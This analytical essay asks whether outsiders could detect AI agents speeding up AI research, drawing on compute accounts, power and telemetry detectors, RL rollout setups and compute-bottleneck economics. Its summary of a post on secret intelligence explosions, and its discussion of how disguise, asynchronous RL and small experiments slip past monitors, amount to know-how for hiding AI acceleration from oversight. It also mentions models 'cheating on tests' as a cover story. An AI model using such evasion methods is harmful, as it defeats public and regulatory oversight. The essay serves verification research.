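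Revenue is also an incomplete measure of how much computing goes to serving users. Free users need chips but bring in no revenue, and some customers use a developer's models through another company that pays for the computing. For example, Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion for OpenAI's inference in 2024 presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running licensed OpenAI models in its own products.

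Counting chips avoids the problem of margins, but the counts are uncertain. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Even if we knew that customers needed exactly 870,000 of them, about half the median estimate, the remainder could be anywhere from 380,000 to 1.3 million. We couldn't detect the 209,000 in the tenfold case within a range that wide.

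Better data would shrink these errors, and a verified disclosure of total and customer compute could remove most of them. But subtracting customer compute from the total still wouldn't isolate the agents' use, because the remainder also includes final training runs, all experiments, synthetic data generation and idle machines. Reinforcement learning makes the agents' share even harder to separate because it mixes inference with training. If a developer stopped $1 billion worth of unpromising experiments and gave the chips to agents, its research might speed up a great deal while the remainder stayed the same.

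Subtracting customer use from total compute would work better for detecting a much larger change. If Anthropic's R&D share of compute had risen from just over half to nine-tenths in one quarter, with the same customers and revenue, even a rough estimate might have revealed it. A developer that wanted to avoid detection could disguise how much compute its customers use, and people have considered ways to do this.

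### Could a developer hide a rapid acceleration?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether a company could go through an intelligence explosion without the public knowing. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field of interest. The author thinks a secret one is somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

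A company might want secrecy because it fears that rivals would race harder, that spies would steal the model, or that its own government would slow it down or take it over. The main argument that secrecy could work is that AI workers may keep secrets better than people do. Hundreds of people would normally know about a project of this size, but a small team of senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers instead. The company could monitor everything those workers write and erase their memory afterwards.

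Observers would also learn little from watching data centres. Most of the construction would happen before the explosion began, for ordinary commercial reasons, and a data centre that serves weak models to consumers looks much like one that runs powerful agents for the company's own use. If the explosion took only a few months, observers would have little time to notice a difference.

According to the post, the subtraction method might catch such a company, but it could also fail. A developer with a secret lead could use it to make small, cheap models that compete with everyone else's best ones. Outsiders would assume that these models needed far more chips than they did. If they estimated that serving customers cost $3 billion when it actually cost $1 billion, they would underestimate research spending by $2 billion.

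The agents in the earlier example use a small part of the capacity that OpenAI already has. The most natural objection is that computing sites are visible, and the post includes a satellite image of OpenAI's Stargate project to make that point, but the image shows capacity, not how it is used. The objection is stronger if the acceleration needs more and more chips to continue, because somebody would then have to build more sites while it is under way.

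Another objection is that companies have to keep raising money, which is hard to do with a secret product. The post's cost estimates range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. It notes that private companies had already financed a $54 billion gas project and that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

Funding is easier to find now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion. At the low end, that could pay for the post's main case several times over.

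But Anthropic disclosed a good deal to the public to get that offering. The filing contains the compute split, and Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. A listed company also has to report to investors every quarter. Those reports would show a sudden rise in total spending, but they might not show a shift within the R&D budget.

Training a powerful model might require feedback from many users, in which case the developer would have to release a model close to its best. It would also need revenue from customers unless it had enough cash. The post suggests selling weaker models to the public, or giving limited access to a few firms that pay a lot for intellectual work, such as quantitative trading companies. If people asked why the best model was late, the developer could say the model kept cheating on its tests and needed more work.

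One commenter doubted the premise because they expected steady acceleration with no sudden jump. They also expected strong competition from cheap models that are nearly as good, which would reduce the profit from a secret lead. The author replied that steady progress inside a company can look sudden from outside. If a developer keeps the same release schedule while its research speeds up, each release will be a bigger step than the last.

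A few employees would still know, but a researcher who announced on social media that the explosion had started might sound like one more person overhyping AI. A commenter answered that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence. The author then became a bit more optimistic that whistleblowers could make credible claims, and advised potential whistleblowers to work out beforehand what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

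## Can power meters or telemetry tell research from ordinary inference?

A developer can start a lot of new research without changing its total spending or number of chips. An inspector might learn more by measuring the chips as they run, because different computations draw power in different patterns. In several tests published in 2026, such measurements distinguished undisguised training from inference more than 95% of the time. But much of a developer's research is itself inference, and none of the tests distinguished that from inference for customers.

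### The physical signature of training

When a model answers a user, the chips run a forward pass, feeding the input through the weights to get an output. A training step starts with a forward pass too. The chips then run a backward pass to work out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

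During training, the optimiser update briefly lowers a chip's power draw, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving numbers in and out of memory and so does less arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip made training especially easy to recognise on a single chip.

A large training run also has a slower rhythm. Thousands of chips each process their share of the data, then exchange results before the next step can begin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements to describe a cycle that repeats about once a second, in which the chips compute for 55% to 80% of each step and power drops by about 30% while they exchange results. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so their power rises and falls together. An overheated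 chip or a congested network link can slow the cycle for seconds to hours.

The rhythmic variation in power draw comes from many chips working in step, so it nearly vanishes on one chip. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, it amounts to only a few watts.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A server handles many requests together, with some finishing and others joining at every step. The power draw fluctuates, sometimes by a lot, but usually not in a regular cycle.

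### How well the detectors work

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second. The chip ran inference and three kinds of training on 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. It also ran 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorted the traces into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a much slower probe would work.

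Rahman and Tajdari used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Once a second, they recorded nine values, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and was over 99% accurate on kinds of chip left out of its training data.

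That accuracy still leaves many false alarms in a large fleet. The classifier labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 30,000 chips at any given time in a fleet of a million that only served customers. An inspector can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but will then miss more real training.

A classifier can also fail on work that differs from the examples it learned from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings from the same type of chip. One mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill windows as training, and the other mislabelled all of them. Mislabelling prefill would be a serious fault in a monitor for AI agents, because agents read far more than they write. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured two agent workloads for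 *ROSE* and found that prefill accounted for 77% and 86% of all tokens.

Sensors on individual chips are impractical at data-centre scale, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied what could be detected with a single meter on the incoming power. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated them. In each simulation, one dominant job took 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The dominant job was either inference or a synchronous training run, in which all the chips keep in step.

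Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, computes the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for the strongest line that runs through all the frames without large jumps in frequency. The search covers rhythms from about one cycle every three seconds to 1.7 cycles a second. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of the training runs that operators didn't try to hide, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

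A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that accumulates evidence over many windows, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Their results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training half follows published measurements, but the team had to devise the inference half and has not checked it against real recordings.

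In November, Kimpson tested a different approach on a single H200. The operator declares what the chip will run, the inspector records those workloads, and a monitor raises an alarm when the electrical current no longer resembles the recordings. The monitor therefore needs no examples of training. Over a test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training inserted into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

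This monitor depends heavily on a complete declaration. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prefill. When the recordings were short and came from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same decode work on other days. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million weights. A commercial site serves many models to customers whose habits change, and the recordings would have to cover all of that work.

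Deliberate disguise can lower the detection rates in all these approaches, though often at a considerable cost to the operator.

### Who has to install the sensors

| Sensor | Place | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Around the power cables of each monitored chip | An inspector who can open the servers, and probably a continuous presence on site |
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Inside the chip | Whoever runs the machines must pass on the readings, and the inspector needs a way to trust them |
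| Power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | On the supply to a rack or a whole facility | A tamper-evident meter that the inspector owns, with at least two readings a second |

None of these sensors works without access to the site. The power meter comes closest, since the utility already has a cable there. But an hourly reading or a monthly bill averages out a power pattern that repeats every second. In the simulation, even a meter that took one reading a second found only 33% of the training runs.

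The built-in counters need no new hardware, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume a tamper-proof path from the counter to the monitor, signed messages, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant read paths and trusted monitoring firmware do not exist yet.

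Cloud companies are in a better position, because a company that controls the underlying system can read the counters without relying on the customer. Microsoft or Amazon could in principle use today's chips to start classifying the work of customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That wouldn't help the public unless the cloud company disclosed the results.

### The same computation for different purposes

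Suppose an inspector has all of this access and a detector that never makes a mistake. Two agents run on the same model in the same building, one fixing a bug in a bank's payment software and the other fixing a bug in the program that will train the developer's next model. Both read files, which is prefill, and write code, which is decode. The detector correctly reports inference in both cases, though only the second agent is doing AI research.

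Developers have good reasons to run research and ordinary inference on one system. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents two language models, describes a single inference library that handles customer traffic, the company's internal use, automated evaluations and the attempts models generate during reinforcement learning. Any speed-up to the library benefits all four.

Kimpson's declaration check would probably not help either, because it tests whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. If the operator has declared that the chip serves a certain model, the recordings contain that model's prefill and decode, and a research agent's requests also produce prefill and decode. An inspector needs the company's own logs to learn who sent a request and why.

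The pattern of a site's load over a whole day might offer a weak clue, because customer demand rises and falls while research agents can work through the night. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real customer requests on eight chips and found that the chips used on average only 18.9% of their computing capacity, because operators keep enough machines for the busiest moments. If a site's load became much flatter, other work would be filling the idle hours. That work could be automated research, evaluations, synthetic data generation or customers' own overnight jobs, such as summarising a million documents.

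Ansari suggests that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more from extra compute at inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful. Regulators have assumed that dangerous capabilities arise mainly in training, and the governance literature has no comprehensive framework for inference-time compute yet.

### Reinforcement learning on separate machines

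Even a training run can consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model's attempts at a task rollouts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, break the process into a loop:

1. The training program picks a batch of tasks, say 100 programming problems.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each. With eight attempts per problem, that gives 800 rollouts. This is inference.
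3. A program scores each attempt, for example by running the code against a set of tests. If no program can judge the answers, another model may do it, which is more inference.
4. The training program compares the attempts at each problem and computes how much to reinforce or discourage each one.
5. The chips run forward and backward passes on the attempts, and the optimiser updates the weights.
6. The new weights go to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

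In one common method, called GRPO, the fourth step uses this formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so the update makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, although the developer has used compute on eight rollouts.

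Only the fifth step has the backward pass and optimiser update that the detectors look for, and the rollouts usually take longer than that step. On workloads based on real requests, Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% and 58% of the time per loop, and they cite other studies that found 70% to over 90%. Long answers raise the share because the model writes them token by token and the update can't start until the slowest ones finish. Gao and colleagues found that rollouts took more than 70% of the time for agents that work through a task over many turns.

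Many developers now use separate chips for the training and inference parts of a run. The largest run with a published split trained Beam, an open model by Reflection AI. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it used up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference, and produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. An inspector who counted only chips with the physical signature of training would miss the inference chips, which made up 82% of the total.

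Other runs divide the chips differently. Rollouts took 16 of 24 chips in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and 256 of 512 in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trained a model to operate a computer. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), also on computer use, they took 8 of 32, while 70 ordinary servers ran the desktops on which the model practised. Rollouts may account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the chips, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

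The two groups of chips don't have to be in the same building. Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba built a system that runs rollouts on chips that are serving customers at the same time, potentially in another data centre. Customers' requests come first, and the rollouts use the spare capacity. The system has to update the weights at the other site after each training step, but over 95% of the values stay the same, so it sends only the changes. Sending them took less than 20 seconds on a fairly slow connection.

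In experiments with up to 48 training chips and 64 serving chips, the system completed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much training in the same time as systems with a fixed set of chips, while still meeting its response-time targets for customers. The extra capacity comes from existing machines. A single chip in such a system can serve a customer and help train the next model within the same second, and a power probe on its cable would record the combined power used for both.

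Rollouts do differ from customer service in some ways. The training program knows the whole batch of tasks in advance, many tasks return in later rounds, and the model changes after every update. The last difference might be detectable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring chips' memory for changes to the weights, and guess that this could be feasible in under three years. Like the other sensors, it would require access to the machines, and it wouldn't identify research agents in general, because an agent that writes code or reads logs normally works with fixed weights.

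### When the rhythm misleads

Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on simulated jobs whose type they knew. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they did much worse when the researchers changed the jobs' rhythm.

| Simulated job | Is it training? | Share labelled as training by the three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with requests that arrive in regular waves | No | 100%, 100%, 100% |
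| A chip's power controller switching up and down | No | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Asynchronous training, with an irregular rhythm | Yes | 47%, 59%, 100% |

Real inference can also draw power in a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations and groups of servers that do only prefill under steady demand. A developer that tests a new model on a million questions might therefore trigger an alarm for training. The researchers also simulated a job that performs every phase of a training step and then throws away the new weights. All three classifiers flagged it every time, and no power meter could distinguish it from real training, because the two jobs draw power identically. An alarm means that a job is running on a training-like schedule, and an inspector would have to find out what the job is.

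In reinforcement learning, "asynchronous" means that the rollout machines keep generating while the training machines update the weights. All the reinforcement learning for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) worked this way, and the rollout machines received new weights without waiting for unfinished attempts. This removes pauses that might otherwise have created a regular pattern on the inference side. The table's last row uses "asynchronous" in a different sense, so it does not show how often a meter would detect a modern reinforcement learning run.

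The training side could also be hard to recognise. The Qwen-CUA run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or roughly seven minutes per update, while the facility detector looks for a rhythm of about one beat per second. The chips may still show a faster rhythm within each update, as they process the data in portions and exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test that case, and list training without synchronised steps among the limits of their study.

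### Small experiments among other jobs

Most experiments use far fewer chips than a final training run. In the facility simulation, four small training runs each used 1.25% of the peak power, and they also ran in the innocent scenario. The researchers set the alarm threshold high enough that the site would pass with these jobs running. This was sensible because they were looking for one dominant run, but it means the detector is designed not to flag small experiments.

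A job using 1.25% of the power in one of the Abilene buildings would draw about 1.8 megawatts, enough for roughly a thousand H100s with cooling. The overnight comparison of data filters would need much less. Several hundred such experiments, each with its own pattern of power use, would tend to blur together in the building's total.

Power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a site has done, so adding up its energy use instead of looking for a rhythm in its power draw would not solve the problem. Sensors on each chip could find many of the small runs because they do not depend on thousands of chips working in sync, but an inspector would need them on every chip in the fleet.

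Even a complete list of training jobs would mix the developer's experiments with routine product updates and fine-tuning for customers. An experiment also has the same power trace whether a person or an agent designed it. If agents started choosing the experiments and chose much better ones, the number of training jobs might not change.

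## Does faster research need more hardware after all?

Outsiders can't easily tell from spending records or sensors how much research AI agents do. But that research includes experiments that run on chips, so there may be a limit to how much it can speed up without outsiders noticing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's case before arguing against it. In that case, machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Once a developer has made its experiments as efficient as it can, more researchers add little, because they have no chips to test their ideas on. New ideas also get harder to find, so progress on a fixed number of chips eventually slows. If the sceptic is right, a developer can sustain a large acceleration only by adding hardware.

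### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Let L be a developer's research labour, from both people and agents, let C be its compute for experiments, and let output be the pace of software progress. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. Suppose better agents then raise L to 10 while C stays at 1.

Suppose first that labour can make up for much of the missing compute, for example because researchers design better experiments and stop bad ones early. A common formula for this is a square root:

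output = √(L × C) = √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.2

Now suppose that labour and compute substitute poorly, so that a shortage of either one holds everything up:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/C) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

In this bottleneck case, extra labour shrinks only the first term. Even unlimited labour leaves 1 ÷ 0.5, so output can never exceed 2.

In the square-root case, a developer could make its research ten times as fast by using 100 times the labour and no extra experiment compute. The agents need chips for their own inference, but the same chips supply more labour as models become more efficient. In the bottleneck case, a tenfold speed-up takes more than five times the experiment compute, however many agents there are. A developer that splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could at most double its R&D compute by ceasing to serve customers, and would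 need new hardware for the rest. But even in the bottleneck case, a speed-up of up to 1.8x needs no new chips, so the objection limits the size of a hidden acceleration without ruling one out.

Both formulas belong to a family that economists use to describe production:

output = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. The square-root case is the limit as ρ approaches 0, and the bottleneck case is ρ = −1. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The table holds experiment compute fixed.

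| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 (an estimate for US manufacturing) | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results are fairly close with ten times the labour. A developer in the early stages of automation would therefore learn little about the maximum speed-up from the speed-up so far.

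### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Forethought's best guess for AI research is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace or higher. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI agents could change it a thousandfold. Those studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option that has no equivalent in manufacturing.

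These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't supply a better one. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers. It also cites a survey in which eight researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one. Their median answer was six times. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could viably accept a low ceiling.

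A more substantial disagreement is about which input is fixed. Researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if better algorithms made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the bottleneck case, a sixfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run six times as many experiments, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 12.

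The sceptic replies that the useful experiments are those close in size to the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't let the developer run more of these, because it uses the same algorithms to improve its biggest models, and the experiments have to keep pace with those models. If so, the ceiling stays at 2.

Forethought answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is strong evidence that such experiments have not been the main limit so far. It is weaker evidence about a future with abundant AI agents, because human labour may have been the scarcer input until now.

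Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output on fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output.

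Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. When compute was counted in operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. When it was counted in experiments the size of a frontier model, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more labour achieves nothing without more such experiments. An operation had become cheaper relative to wages, but a frontier-sized experiment had become more expensive.

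Neither figure deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That effectively assumes the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

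### Gains that appear only in large runs

Hardware might also limit progress later, when a developer uses a new method in a training run. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations. The innovations they tested explained less than 10x. They estimated from other studies that the remaining ones also explained less than 10x, which multiplies to less than 100x for small models.

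The missing part seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the architecture that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which takes more compute to reach. By extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360x. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text contributed 3.7x. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

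The extrapolation is very long, because the models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also left out better training data because they considered the existing estimates too uncertain. That could be a large omission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most software progress.

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, part of what people have measured as software progress came from growing hardware. The Transformer dates from 2017, but its benefit grew every year because training runs kept getting larger. On fixed hardware, that part of the progress would stop.

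Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with two formulas. A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

- usual assumption: capability = A × T
- extreme dependence on scale: capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, each formula gives 100. If agents then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, the usual formula gives 10,000, but the extreme one still gives 100. This is because the new algorithms bring no benefit until the developer has enough training compute for bigger runs. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as a limiting case, not as a description of current AI.

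Leading developers already have large clusters. A developer that already trains at 10^26 operations can immediately get the full benefit of a new method that works best at that scale. Scale dependence is a reason to expect slower software progress on fixed hardware than in the past, but it doesn't imply that progress would stop.

### How much compute did past discoveries take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. At the usual 16-bit precision, an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. Running at 40% of that peak, one chip could perform all of them in about 28 hours. The Transformer, which contributed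 most to the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, therefore took very little compute to develop, although its full value appeared only in much larger runs.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a strict limit on compute. About half would have needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no operations, because they were faster ways to compute the same result and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

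He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That may be too optimistic about research on limited hardware, because he counted innovations without measuring their value, and the half that exceeded the limit could have been more important. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have looked for less compute-intensive ways to test their ideas.

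The compute used to develop each innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. This would be a serious obstacle for a university laboratory but not for a leading developer. The operations are about 1% of the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example, and the chips are less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

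Published papers understate the compute used in the whole search, however, because they usually leave out failed experiments and later full-scale tests. If every success in 2028 comes with 100 failures of the same size, the total is about 10^26 operations, which would take 32,000 H100s three months at 16-bit precision. OpenAI could run that on roughly 2% of its 2025 fleet. Full-scale tests are a bigger problem, because a single one can use as much compute as a final training run. Leading developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than final runs, so they evidently find a great deal of experimentation worthwhile.

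### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI could cause a large but temporary speed-up in research, or it could speed up research enough to produce still better AI even sooner on the same chips. Which happens depends on the returns to research, r, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If agents do all the research, each doubling of software takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

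Estimates of r fall on both sides of that threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the returns on capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from the returns on efficiency, how much research AI can do on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to exceed 1. He puts the returns on capability at 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

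| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, from Epoch AI's analysis, which Eth and Davidson cite | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| All AI software, in Forethought's simulation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Efficiency of automated research, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The image recognition figure comes from years when researchers also had more and more compute. If output follows the square root of the product of labour and compute, extra labour alone yields half the returns, and the figure falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought's range already includes an adjustment for limited compute, but Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the agents and leaves out the compute for experiments and training. In his simulations a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time, and a shortage of experiment compute could only lower that percentage.

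Forethought's simulation, which holds compute constant, gives a more dramatic result. Once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will then fit into one year. But this result depends on the assumption that labour can substitute for compute as well as it does in the square-root case, so compute sets no ceiling on the pace of research. In a separate analysis of bottlenecks, Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. That is much more than three years of progress, which Forethought equates with 1,000-fold growth.

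Cunningham and colleagues try to judge whether AI progress has already passed the threshold. They take r to be about 1. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using Anthropic's survey of its own staff, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over the same period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's models gained 16 points. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure would be even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing.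 If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point.

An acceleration that falls short of this threshold can still be very large. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and AI capacity at first doubles every three days. Progress then slows, but the first year brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, and the second year brings about one and a half years' worth.

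Developers could supply the most useful missing number, the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli finds that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs to his model together. The acceleration never occurs in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

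### Why growing hardware hides the answer

Past trends could show how much research depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. From 2019 to 2025, this time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

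In the model, only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, so the forecast is not evidence against one. They tested part of their forecasting model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms, and the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. This shows that more compute improves models when the algorithms stay the same, not that researchers need more compute to find better algorithms.

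The historical trend can't show that either, because labour and compute grew together. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year while the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If labour and compute both triple, output triples in both the square-root case and the bottleneck case.

Agents could break this pattern by making labour grow much faster than compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in six months in the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference. But hardware is still growing quickly. Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip performance per dollar is also improving, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that the two companies'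 computing capacity will grow about fourfold in 2026.

This growth hides most of the difference between the two formulas. Suppose labour again rises tenfold, but experiment compute rises fourfold.

| Experiment compute | Output, square-root case | Output, bottleneck case |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Four times as much | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Compute is hardly a bottleneck when chips arrive this fast. Outsiders can see the extra hardware, as the sceptics predict, but can infer little about research from it. The developer may have ordered it to serve more customers or train bigger models, and its spending would rise in the same way whether or not agents had made its researchers more productive.

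The same problem affects estimates based on finished models. Suppose a new model performs as if effective compute had grown 24-fold in a year. Software contributed sixfold if training compute grew fourfold, twelvefold if it only doubled, and threefold if it grew eightfold. An outsider can't tell from total spending which is correct, because a developer can spend four times as much without putting four times as much compute into any one model. Someone with access to the internal figures can make a better estimate, and METR found that compute growth does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

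Software progress can cause some of the hardware growth. Better algorithms make a better product, which brings in revenue and investment to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. An outsider who credits the next model's improvement to those chips will miss the earlier software gain that helped pay for them.

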